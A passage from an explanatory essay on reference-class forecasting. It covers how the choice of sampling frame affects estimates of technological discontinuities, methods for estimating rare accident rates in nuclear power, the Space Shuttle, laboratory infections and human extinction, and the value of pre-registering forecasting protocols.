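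The same history can also give different yearly rates, depending on how the trends are combined. In AI Impacts' data, the average trend had a 0.1% yearly rate of large robust discontinuities, but when the team pooled the years from all the trends, the rate of discontinuities was about 0.02%. For example, if one trend had a single jump in 50 years and another had a single jump in 4,950 years, their separate rates would be 2% and 0.02%, which average about 1%. Pooling them would give two jumps in 5,000 years, or 0.04%. Pooling makes sense if the risk is the same every year. AI Impacts warns that its pooled figure depends heavily on thousands of early years with poor data. It is also doubtful that a year in ancient Egypt carried the same risk as a year in a modern laboratory.

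Even within modern times, the risk may not be constant. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) followed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. New records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next tended to take. Yin and Wang mostly counted attempts instead of years and included records of every size, so their result may not hold for century-sized jumps. But Grace noticed a similar pattern in AI Impacts' data. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If jumps cluster, a single average rate is too high for a technology that has gone a long time without a jump and too low for one that has just had one.

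### Larger frames

A mathematical conjecture is a convenient unit because it has a date when it was posed and, if it is ever solved, a date when it was solved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a dataset of conjectures that AI Impacts found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. The team wanted to know how long conjectures stay open, and it avoided the mistake of averaging only the solved ones.

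It used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose two of five conjectures were solved, after 20 and 60 years, and the other three are still open after 40, 80 and 100 years. At 20 years, one of the five is solved, so the estimated share still open is 80%. The 40-year-old conjecture drops out of the count after 40 years, because nobody knows whether or when it will be solved. At 60 years, one of the three remaining conjectures is solved, and the share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. Someone who looked only at the two solved conjectures would conclude that none stays open for more than 60 years.

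The method gave a curve for the real list close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which means a conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any given year. The researcher Tom Davidson later used this rate as one of several reference classes for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human).

The Wikipedia frame is independent of the team that used it, but not of the outcome. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the rate too high. They may also remember conjectures because they were especially hard, which would make it too low. The rate is also out of date, because it is based on data up to 2020 and so describes mathematics done almost entirely by people. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model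 made ten mathematical advances announced on a single day in August, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős.

Product catalogs are another source not made for forecasting. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) combined the catalogs of two electronic parts distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, into 1.74 million product records. For each capability, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, they tracked a yearly benchmark near the best products on sale. They counted a gain of more than about 26% over the previous benchmark as an advance. In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 78% of the episodes of advance lasted only one year.

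They also used rules to build a larger set of 204 capabilities, which is closer to full enumeration. But one rule required a capability to change by at least 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, or about 41%, which excluded capabilities that had barely improved. Although this was reasonable for studying how progress happens, anyone who used the set to estimate how often capabilities improve would be selecting on the outcome, despite having started from an excellent frame. A gain of 26% is also far smaller than the jumps AI Impacts was looking for, so the 78% cannot be used in place of the 32%.

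The patent system is the widest frame. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, began with 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Patent examiners had classified each one under both an American and an international system. The researchers treated the overlap between an American class and an international class as a possible technology, so the patents in both "internal-combustion engines" and "internal-combustion piston engines" form one domain. They discarded overlaps no larger than chance would produce and those with fewer than 100 patents, which left 1,757 domains containing 97% of the patents.

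Nobody has measured the performance of 1,757 technologies over time, so the team predicted it. It had measured rates of improvement for 30 technologies, and found that technologies improve faster when their patents are more central in the network of citations, meaning that they lie on more of the paths connecting other patents. If *X* is a domain's average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated yearly rate of improvement is

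*K* = e^(6.217*X* − 4.974)

multiplied by a statistical correction. Without the correction, a centrality of 0.3 implies improvement of about 4% a year, 0.5 implies 15% and 0.7 implies 54%.

Most technologies improve slowly. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal to 229% for network management software, but 83% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Only 201 of the 1,757 domains (11%) improve faster than computer chips, which improve by 36.5% a year. In computing and communications, 106 of 174 domains (61%) do. Someone listing technologies from memory in the 2020s might well name mostly computing technologies, and would then greatly overestimate how fast technology in general improves.

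These rates cannot show how often technologies jump, because the method assumes smooth exponential growth, but they help in interpreting jumps. For chips, a sudden doubling in performance equals about two years of progress, which AI Impacts would not count as a discontinuity. For candles, which improve by an estimated 2.8% a year, it equals about 25 years, which would count. A list with many slow technologies will therefore tend to show more discontinuities, even if the underlying inventions are equally impressive.

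### What completeness costs

The frames with the most cases contain the least information about each one. AI Impacts' researchers could find out why the *Great Eastern* was so large and whether a different trend line would remove the jump in ship size, but nobody can do that for every patent domain.

| Study | Source of cases | How the researchers judged each case | Evidence about jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
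| AI Impacts | Suggestions and searches | Historical data and a judgment on each trend | Measured, but in cases chosen for jumps |
| Sempere | Wikipedia list of technologies | One person's reading | A judgment for each technology |
| M'Hamdi and Jeong | Parts catalogs | Specifications of products on sale | Measured, but only in electronics |
| Singh and colleagues | US patents | Prediction from patent citations | None |

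Measured data on many technologies would help, but the supply is limited. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assembled data on 53 technologies and modeled each as a random walk around an exponential trend. They estimated how large the forecast errors usually are and how they grow with time. An analyst could use these estimates to say how unusual a jump is compared with a technology's normal ups and downs, which could replace some of the judgment in calling a jump "robust". But the sample includes only technologies for which someone kept records. Singh and colleagues point out that technologies with reliable measurements cover less than 15% of US patents, and that such measurements are rare or absent in large fields such as software and clinical medicine.

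Even the patent count is incomplete for emerging technologies, which matter most for forecasting new technology. The 100-patent minimum removed more than 11,000 small domains. They contain only about 2% of all patents, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some may be important emerging technologies.

A researcher can recover some depth by coding the whole list quickly, then studying a random sample of the entries closely and using it to correct the quick coding. Suppose a quick reading of 1,000 technologies marks 200 as having jumped and 800 as not. The researcher then collects full data on 40 chosen at random from each group and finds that 12 of the first 40 did jump, as did one of the second 40. Applying those rates to the full groups gives 30% of 200 plus 2.5% of 800, which is 60 + 20 = 80 jumps, or 8% of the list.

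A quarter of those 80 come from the group dismissed after the quick reading. Sempere's estimate of 4 in 50 corrects for false jumps among the 12 technologies he rated as big, but it assumes that he missed no large robust discontinuities among the other 38. Checking even ten of those 38 at random would test that assumption.

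## Estimating accident rates from few events and incomplete records

Even a complete list may contain few accidents. A forecaster might find every launch of a new rocket but only one or two failures, or none. If all 50 launches have succeeded, the observed failure rate is 0%, but the next launch still has some risk of failure.

### No failures in 50 trials

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple answer in the eighteenth century. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it will occur in the next trial at

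(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first trial. In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. After 50 launches without a failure, the estimated failure rate is 1/52, or 1.9%.

A version named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys adds only half a failure and half a success:

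(*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1)

This gives 0.5/51, or 1.0%. The method starts with more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, which suits systems that almost always work or almost always fail.

The rule of three gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. For 50 launches, the limit is about 6%. A rocket with a failure rate above 6% would have less than a 5% chance of 50 straight successes.

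These differences matter more over a longer period. The chance of at least one failure in the next 50 launches is 29% under the Jeffreys version, 50% under Laplace's rule, and 95% at the rule-of-three limit. When there are no recorded failures, the forecaster's starting assumption largely determines the answer. Tom Davidson later generalized Laplace's rule so that forecasters could choose that assumption. The assumption matters much less once there are some failures. For ten failures in 500 launches, Laplace's rule gives a failure rate of 2.2% per launch and the Jeffreys version gives 2.1%.

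When exposure *T* is measured in units such as reactor-years instead of as a number of trials, the three formulas become (*s* + 1)/*T*, (*s* + ½)/*T* and, when there have been no events, 3/*T*.

### Counting nuclear core damage

Nuclear power has a long operating record and few severe accidents, but there is no official list of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that oversees the field, does not publish data on past accidents, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*. It does publish the total exposure, which was about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024 (IAEA, 2025). Its reactor database listed 417 reactors in July 2026, which would bring the total to about 21,000 reactor-years by the end of that year.

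The best-known cases of severe core damage, in which a reactor's fuel melts or breaks up, are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three accidents in 21,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 7,000. The Jeffreys version gives 1 in 6,000 and Laplace's rule 1 in 5,250, so the choice of formula matters little here compared with the choice of what to count.

| What the analyst counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Expected in ten years with 417 reactors |
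|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 10,500 | 0.4 |
| Those two and Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 0.6 |
| Damaged reactors, without Chernobyl | 4 | 1 in 5,250 | 0.8 |
| Damaged reactors, with Chernobyl | 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 1.0 |
| Damaged reactors, with six lesser accidents | 11 | 1 in 1,900 | 2.2 |

An analyst who leaves out Chernobyl because of its Soviet design must also leave out the operating years of every other reactor of that design. Those years are a small share of the total, so removing them would hardly change the first row.

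Fukushima can count as one event or three, because a single tsunami cut off cooling at neighboring reactors and three of them melted down. An estimate of how many reactors the world will lose should count three, while an estimate of how often a disaster will happen should count one. Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, discuss whether accidents at the same site are statistically independent. The three meltdowns plainly were not, and treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

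The last row adds partial melts that few people remember, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The book chapter *General Conclusions* uses 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, a rate of about one per 1,300 reactor-years. That count may be too high, because it includes melts in early designs that nobody would build today, or too low, because operators may have hidden other small melts.

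The estimated rate also depends on the date of the count. Just before Fukushima, there had been two severe accidents in roughly 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 7,200 reactor-years. Just afterward, the rate was one per 4,800. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, note that there is little agreement about how far one such accident should move the estimate. Many of the published estimates date from the years right after Fukushima. An analyst who starts counting because of an accident measures the rate at its peak. The rate has since fallen to about one per 7,000 as reactor-years have accumulated.

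Chance alone makes the rate more uncertain than most of these choices do. With three independent accidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400.

### Comparison with engineers' estimates

The nuclear industry relies on probabilistic risk assessment, a form of inside view. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate the probability of each, and add the probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of this kind, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. *General Conclusions* gives a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for such assessments.

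Raju (2016) argues in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* that the accident record is enough to rule out the industry's analyses with very high confidence, even if safety has varied over time and between regions. This is right for the lowest estimates but not for all of them. If the true rate were 1 accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in 21,000 reactor-years would be about 0.1%. At 1 in 20,000 it would be 9%, which is suspicious but far from conclusive, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 35%. An analyst who counted the Fukushima reactors as three independent accidents would find only a 0.4% chance of that many accidents at a rate of 1 in 20,000, and might wrongly conclude that the record rules out the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

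Engineers may also have estimated the risks they considered fairly well and left others out. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. In their view, only Fukushima came from a known type of risk. Three Mile Island melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments, a problem the study had not considered, and the operators at Chernobyl made errors outside the scope of existing analyses. One melt in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's 1 in 20,000, though a single event can't confirm any rate. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, report a related defense from specialists in risk assessment, who say that many assessments cover only normal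 operation or only failures that begin inside the plant. The totals from those assessments leave out earthquakes and floods, so a forecaster should not use them as the overall accident rate.

### Thresholds and very large losses

In *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) reconstructed a list of accidents from published literature and used the International Nuclear Event Scale, whose highest level is 7. They found that the historical frequency of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world in five random years was 14%, compared with 67% for an accident at level 4 or above. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima reached level 7, while Three Mile Island was a level 5.

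The 14% estimate uses a rate per calendar year, which gives the early decades, when the world had few reactors, the same weight as later ones. Two level 7 accidents in 21,000 reactor-years would imply an 18% chance of another within five years with 417 reactors running.

Wheatley and his coauthors measured severity in dollars because they considered the official scale crude and inconsistent. They searched for sentences that paired terms such as "nuclear power" with terms such as "meltdown" or "leak", and collected 174 accidents that caused a death or at least $50,000 in damage. Small accidents often go unreported, so they based their main estimates on those costing more than $20 million. They estimated that these occur at a rate of between 1 in 500 and 1 in 330 per plant per year. This is at least 14 times the rate of 1 in 7,000 for severe core damage, but the two rates are consistent because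 most of these accidents did not involve a damaged core.

The rate fell from the 1970s until about the time of Chernobyl and then leveled off. Averaging over the whole period would therefore overstate the current rate. The typical accident also became cheaper after Three Mile Island, with the median loss falling to less than a third of its earlier level, but the largest accidents became much worse. Wheatley and colleagues describe the losses since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x*, given that it exceeds *u*, is

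(*x*/*u*)^(−α)

They estimate α at about 0.55. With *u* at $20 million, 8% of accidents above the threshold would cost more than $2 billion, and 0.6% more than $200 billion. When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite mean, and the mean of past losses depends almost entirely on whether the record includes a giant one. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. A forecaster in 2010 could have estimated the frequency of accidents well and still badly underestimated their cost.

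### The Space Shuttle before and after Challenger

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the program's 25th flight, and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman described NASA's estimates of the risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

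The 24 earlier flights could not support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. After 24 safe flights, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the accident rate at 1 in 8, and NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to lower that limit to 1 in 100,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's director of shuttle operations later gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000. Supporting that estimate would still have required about 30,000 safe flights.

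The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, studied the larger reference class of all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's two boosters. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that with special care NASA might get below 1 in 100. He doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. These rates are for one booster, so the shuttle's risk from booster failure is twice as high.

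NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials had a fair reason to narrow the class, because engineers take more care with crewed rockets. But the narrower class had too few flights to show how much the extra care helped, so the officials assumed the success rate they wanted.

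NASA lost two of the space shuttle's 135 missions, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. Big Think puts the failure rate at about 1.5%, or 1 in 68.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| NASA engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Boosters built with special care (1 in 100 each) | 1 in 50 | 2.7 |
| Typical mature boosters (1 in 50 each) | 1 in 25 | 5.4 |
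| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. The other estimates are harder to tell apart, because two losses in that many flights are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 5%.

The booster class also did well partly by luck, because it overstated the danger from boosters and missed a different one. Only *Challenger* was lost to a booster. *Columbia* broke up because foam from the external fuel tank had damaged its wing, and no record of booster flights could have included that risk.

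A record that includes only losses also omits useful information. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights before *Challenger*, and officials treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. In 1988, the shuttle on mission STS-27 returned with severe damage to its heat shield. A third loss would have raised the shuttle's loss rate to 2.2%, according to Big Think.

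The average also hides how the risk changed. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used a risk model built with 30 years of flight experience to estimate the danger of earlier flights. The risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and dropped substantially only after the two accidents. collectSPACE reported that a NASA study of this kind put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA had only a 7% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident. Either NASA was lucky, or the analysts, who knew about both accidents, set the early risk too high.

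A rocket's early flights are usually its most dangerous. Benjamin and colleagues found that in four launch programs, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. A failure rate averaged over all of a rocket's flights therefore understates the risk of its first launch, and the same may be true of other technologies whose makers fix faults as they find them.

### Laboratory accidents missing from the record

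A laboratory infection is easier to hide than a reactor meltdown or the loss of a space shuttle. A worker may blame a fever on something else or not report it for fear of losing a job, and the laboratory's managers may not report an infection for fear of losing funding.

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, searched news stories, books, government reports and journals for incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. They found 71 and call the list a lower bound. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of these. The list also shows that trends in reported accidents can be misleading. It has 19 events from 1975 to 2002, or 0.7 a year, and 28 from 2003 to 2006, or seven a year. At least part of this tenfold rise came from more thorough searching, because an activist group called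 the Sunshine Project requested safety records from many American universities for those four years, and many of the incidents it discovered appear nowhere else. Research on dangerous pathogens also expanded after the anthrax attacks of 2001, so part of the rise may be real.

In an anonymous survey covering 2007 to 2012, laboratory workers in Belgium reported between 74 and 95 infections that had not been made public. Only three Belgian cases were publicly known, which suggests that the public record held 3% to 4% of the total. If *d* is the share of events that enter the record, the true number is the recorded number divided by *d*, so a forecaster would multiply the Belgian record by 26 to 33.

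The right multiplier depends on the kind of accident. The survey covered hospital and diagnostic laboratories as well as research laboratories, and many infections were minor. Deaths and outbreaks are much more likely to become public, so their multiplier should be smaller. Databases of AI incidents compiled from news reports have the same uneven coverage.

Mandatory reporting gives a fuller record. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, report 361 confirmed exposures in Canada alone from 2016 to 2022, about 52 a year. They cover a broader range of pathogens than Manheim and Lewis's list of 71, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure how much Manheim and Lewis missed.

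When there is no complete register, comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate the total number of accidents. Suppose one list has 30 accidents and another has 20, with six on both. The second list includes six of the 30 accidents on the first, or 20%. If it includes the same share of all accidents, there were 20/0.2 = 100 in total. This assumes that appearing on one list does not make an accident more likely to appear on the other. But notorious accidents tend to be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

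Even a better count of accidents would not give a rate without a denominator, such as the number of people working with each pathogen. The 71 events also include missing specimens, deliberate attacks and exposures that infected nobody. A forecaster studying escapes that spread to the public would have to drop most of them and keep cases such as the 2004 SARS infections in Beijing, where two researchers caught the virus and it spread to at least six other people.

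### Extinction and survivorship

No one can record the extinction of their own species, so every human who looks at the past will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the past was.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, examined how much this biases estimates of natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes. They first calculated limits without accounting for the bias. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 a year. The researchers used two other cutoffs. If the rate were 1 in 87,000 a year, surviving 200,000 years would be a tenth as likely as it would be under a negligible risk. If it were about 1 in 14,000, survival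 would be a millionth as likely, and the researchers treat rates higher than this as almost certainly wrong.

These limits also depend on the choice of reference class. Starting the record with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the first limit tenfold, to 1 in 870,000.

They then allowed for the fact that only survivors can do this calculation. In their simplest model, early humans become able to study their own past through a single chance step, such as the origin of language, that is equally likely in any year. Even if this step is extremely unlikely, the limit rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because when extinction is very likely, the few species that produce scientists must do so quickly, before they die out. At an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a typical surviving species would look back on roughly 1,000 years rather than 200,000.

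The bias can be much larger if observers need a long, fixed time to develop. Suppose that no species could produce scientists in less than 190,000 years. Every scientist's species would then have survived at least that long, so only the last 10,000 years would count as evidence. The rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 3,300, about 20 times as high as before.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a strict requirement implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be less than one in a hundred million, and they see no reason to allow for that much luck in survival but none in the speed of cultural development. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, which suggests the timing was not fixed.

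Extinction rates for other species are a much less biased check, because people can observe those extinctions. The higher estimates for mammals are around 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 560,000 a year. That is well below the limits based on the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, though above the 1 in 870,000 based on the genus *Homo*. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

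This argument does not limit the risk from new technology, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and 81 years without extinction give a rule-of-three upper limit of 3.7% a year on the risk of extinction from them.

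## Fixing the rules before seeing the results

A forecaster with a good list of cases and a correct count of exposure can still pick whichever definitions give a convenient answer. Pre-registration removes much of this freedom because researchers make a dated record of the question, the inclusion rules and the planned analysis before they look up the outcomes.

Medical researchers began fixing their rules in advance because a drug trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. A team that sees all the results first can present the most favorable one as the trial's main outcome. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten independent outcomes, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of appearing to work on at least one.

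Psychologists went further with the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Parapsychologists had tried a version of this long before. Wiseman and Watt (2026) write in *Study preregistration* that those early reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary journal articles.

### Evidence that advance rules change results

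*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. The teams running the trials had registered all of the later ones before publication and none of the earlier ones.

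Because registration and date coincide exactly, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift from placebos to effective treatments as the comparison, since the share of trials using placebos barely changed. Another possible explanation is that later trials more often measured deaths and heart attacks, which are harder to prevent than high blood pressure is to lower. But among the trials in their tables whose main outcome was death or a cardiovascular event, the share showing a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

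The best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If those teams had been free to call that their main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%.

The contrast in psychology is just as large. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of 152 ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Psychologists may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt, which would explain part of the gap. But researchers using the ordinary format are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time.

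Pre-registration seems to reduce the share of significant results less when a journal hasn't committed in advance to publishing the study. In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, 21 of 26 pre-registered studies (81%) reported a significant effect, compared with 97% of the 489 that were not pre-registered.

All of this evidence comes from experiments and other studies of people, not from reference classes. Building a reference class probably leaves more room for choice than analyzing a trial, because a trial has a fixed list of patients.

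### A sample protocol

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often a technology whose own developers warned of disaster went on to cause a mass-casualty accident within 30 years. A short protocol could look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Among technologies whose developers warned of disaster, what share caused a mass-casualty accident within 30 years of first use? |
| Sampling frame | Every technology with its own entry in the 1990 edition of a named encyclopedia, if it came into use between 1900 and 1985 |
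| Inclusion | Someone who helped design or build the technology warned, in a document dated before its first use, that an accident could kill at least 100 people |
| Exclusion | Warnings only about deliberate attacks or gradual harm such as pollution, and warnings known only from later recollections |
| Outcome | A single unintended event that killed at least 100 people within a year, if an official inquiry named the technology as a cause |
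| Time window | 30 years from first use, so the last window closes in 2015 |
| Coders | Two people code the warnings and two others code the accidents. Neither pair sees the other's results, and a fifth person settles disagreements |
| Unclear cases | Report their number, and calculate the rate twice, counting all of them as accidents and then none |
| Calculation | For *s* technologies with an accident among *n* included, report (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1) and a 95% interval |
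| Combination | Calculate the rate for all included technologies and for those first used after 1945, and average the two |
| If the classes disagree | If one rate is more than three times the other, report both and no average |
| Changes | Date and explain every change, and also report the result under the original rule |

Excluding later recollections matters because engineers are more likely to remember having warned about a technology if it later killed people. Counting those memories would select cases by their outcome.

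The closest existing model is the protocol for a systematic review, in which researchers collect every study of a question much as a forecaster collects every case. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, checked 100 protocols against 23 decisions from a standard checklist. The typical protocol covered 13 of the decisions. Nearly all the protocols named their sources and eligibility criteria, but only 18% explained what the researchers would do when one study supplied several results. A forecaster faces the same problem with Fukushima, which can count as one accident or as three, because three reactors melted down.

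### How closely researchers follow their plans

Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues examined 100 meta-analyses and found that all of them departed from their plans, typically in nine ways, eight of them undisclosed. Fifty-three changed their eligibility criteria, and only about a quarter of those disclosed the change. The Transmitter's *Reexamining registered reports* describes a similar check of brain-wave research, in which only 15 of 92 published studies fully followed their plans.

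Discrepancies appear to be less common in other fields. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (2026), which covers reviews of light therapy, reports discrepancies in 29 of 129 registered reviews (22%), and major ones in only six. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted as a deviation any decision that appeared in the paper but not the plan, which may explain some of the difference.

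Better preregistration templates help only partly. *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* (2026) reports that a detailed template and peer review both led researchers to write more restrictive plans. Even so, 14 of the 19 resulting papers contained undeclared deviations from the plans.

Many of these changes are probably harmless, but even a sensible-looking one can alter the answer. *Declining trends in adolescent alcohol consumption and related harms* (2026) examines a review of teenage drinking whose researchers left out data from 2020 onward because of the pandemic. They decided to do this after registering their plan, and according to a note in their data file, it changed the direction of some results. Their paper did not mention the change.

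Reviewers often miss such changes because they do not check for them. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) cites a study of 201 pre-registered articles in the PLOS journals, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) offer a tool that uses a language model to match passages in a plan with passages in the paper, so that a person can compare them quickly. A forecaster could make the comparison easier by publishing a table with the planned rule, the rule used and the reason for any change.

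Researchers can change a bad plan partway through. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* argues that pre-registration remains useful when researchers deviate from the plan, provided they report the deviation openly. If the encyclopedia in the sample protocol turned out to list each type of airliner separately, the forecaster should merge those entries and report the rate both with and without the merge.

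### When the author already knows the outcomes

Researchers plan a drug trial before its results exist, but anyone who writes a protocol for studying the history of technology already knows many of the outcomes.

Nuclear power illustrates the problem. The first nuclear plant to supply an electricity grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, and the Chernobyl accident happened 32 years later. About 30 people died in the first months, although estimates of the eventual cancer deaths run into the thousands. Under the sample protocol, nuclear power counts as having had no mass-casualty accident, because Chernobyl fails both the 30-year limit and the rule on deaths within a year. A 35-year window and a count of eventual deaths would reverse that result. Both sets of rules are reasonable, and anyone choosing between them would already know about Chernobyl.

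Researchers who reuse old datasets have the same difficulty. *Transparency in epidemiological analyses of cohort data* (2025) demonstrates a registration in which researchers state what they already know about the data. A forecaster could likewise list every case whose outcome they remember, so that readers can check whether a rule for borderline cases determined whether any of them was included. Dropping the remembered cases would make the rate of disasters among the remaining cases too low, because people remember disasters best.

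Another remedy is to use coders who do not know what the study is for. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues reviewed 21 clinical trials in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). In each trial, blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, usually a subjective one such as whether a wound had healed. The unblinded assessors, who knew which patients had received the treatment, exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Yet the two groups typically agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the difference. In a class of 60 technologies, 3% is about two cases. If four technologies really had an accident, wrongly counting two more would raise the rate from 7% to 10%.

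Other evidence suggests that blinding often makes no difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) found that unblinded assessors had no effect on the harms reported in 858 trials, even for subjective outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that lack of blinding had almost no effect in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, but a clear effect on the estimated benefits of treatment when outcomes were subjective.

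In the sample protocol, blinding should therefore help more with the warnings than with the accidents. Coders need little judgment to decide whether a plane crash killed 100 people, but deciding whether an engineer's memo warned of disaster can take a lot. An assistant could replace the technology's name in each memo and remove anything written after the technology was first used, though coders will still recognize some famous cases.

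Two coders working separately can show how clear the rules are, but when most cases are negative, the raw rate of agreement looks too good. Suppose each coder finds a warning for 10 of 100 technologies, and they agree on only five of these. They also agree on the 85 technologies where neither found a warning, so their overall agreement is 90%. Two coders who each picked ten technologies at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

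κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

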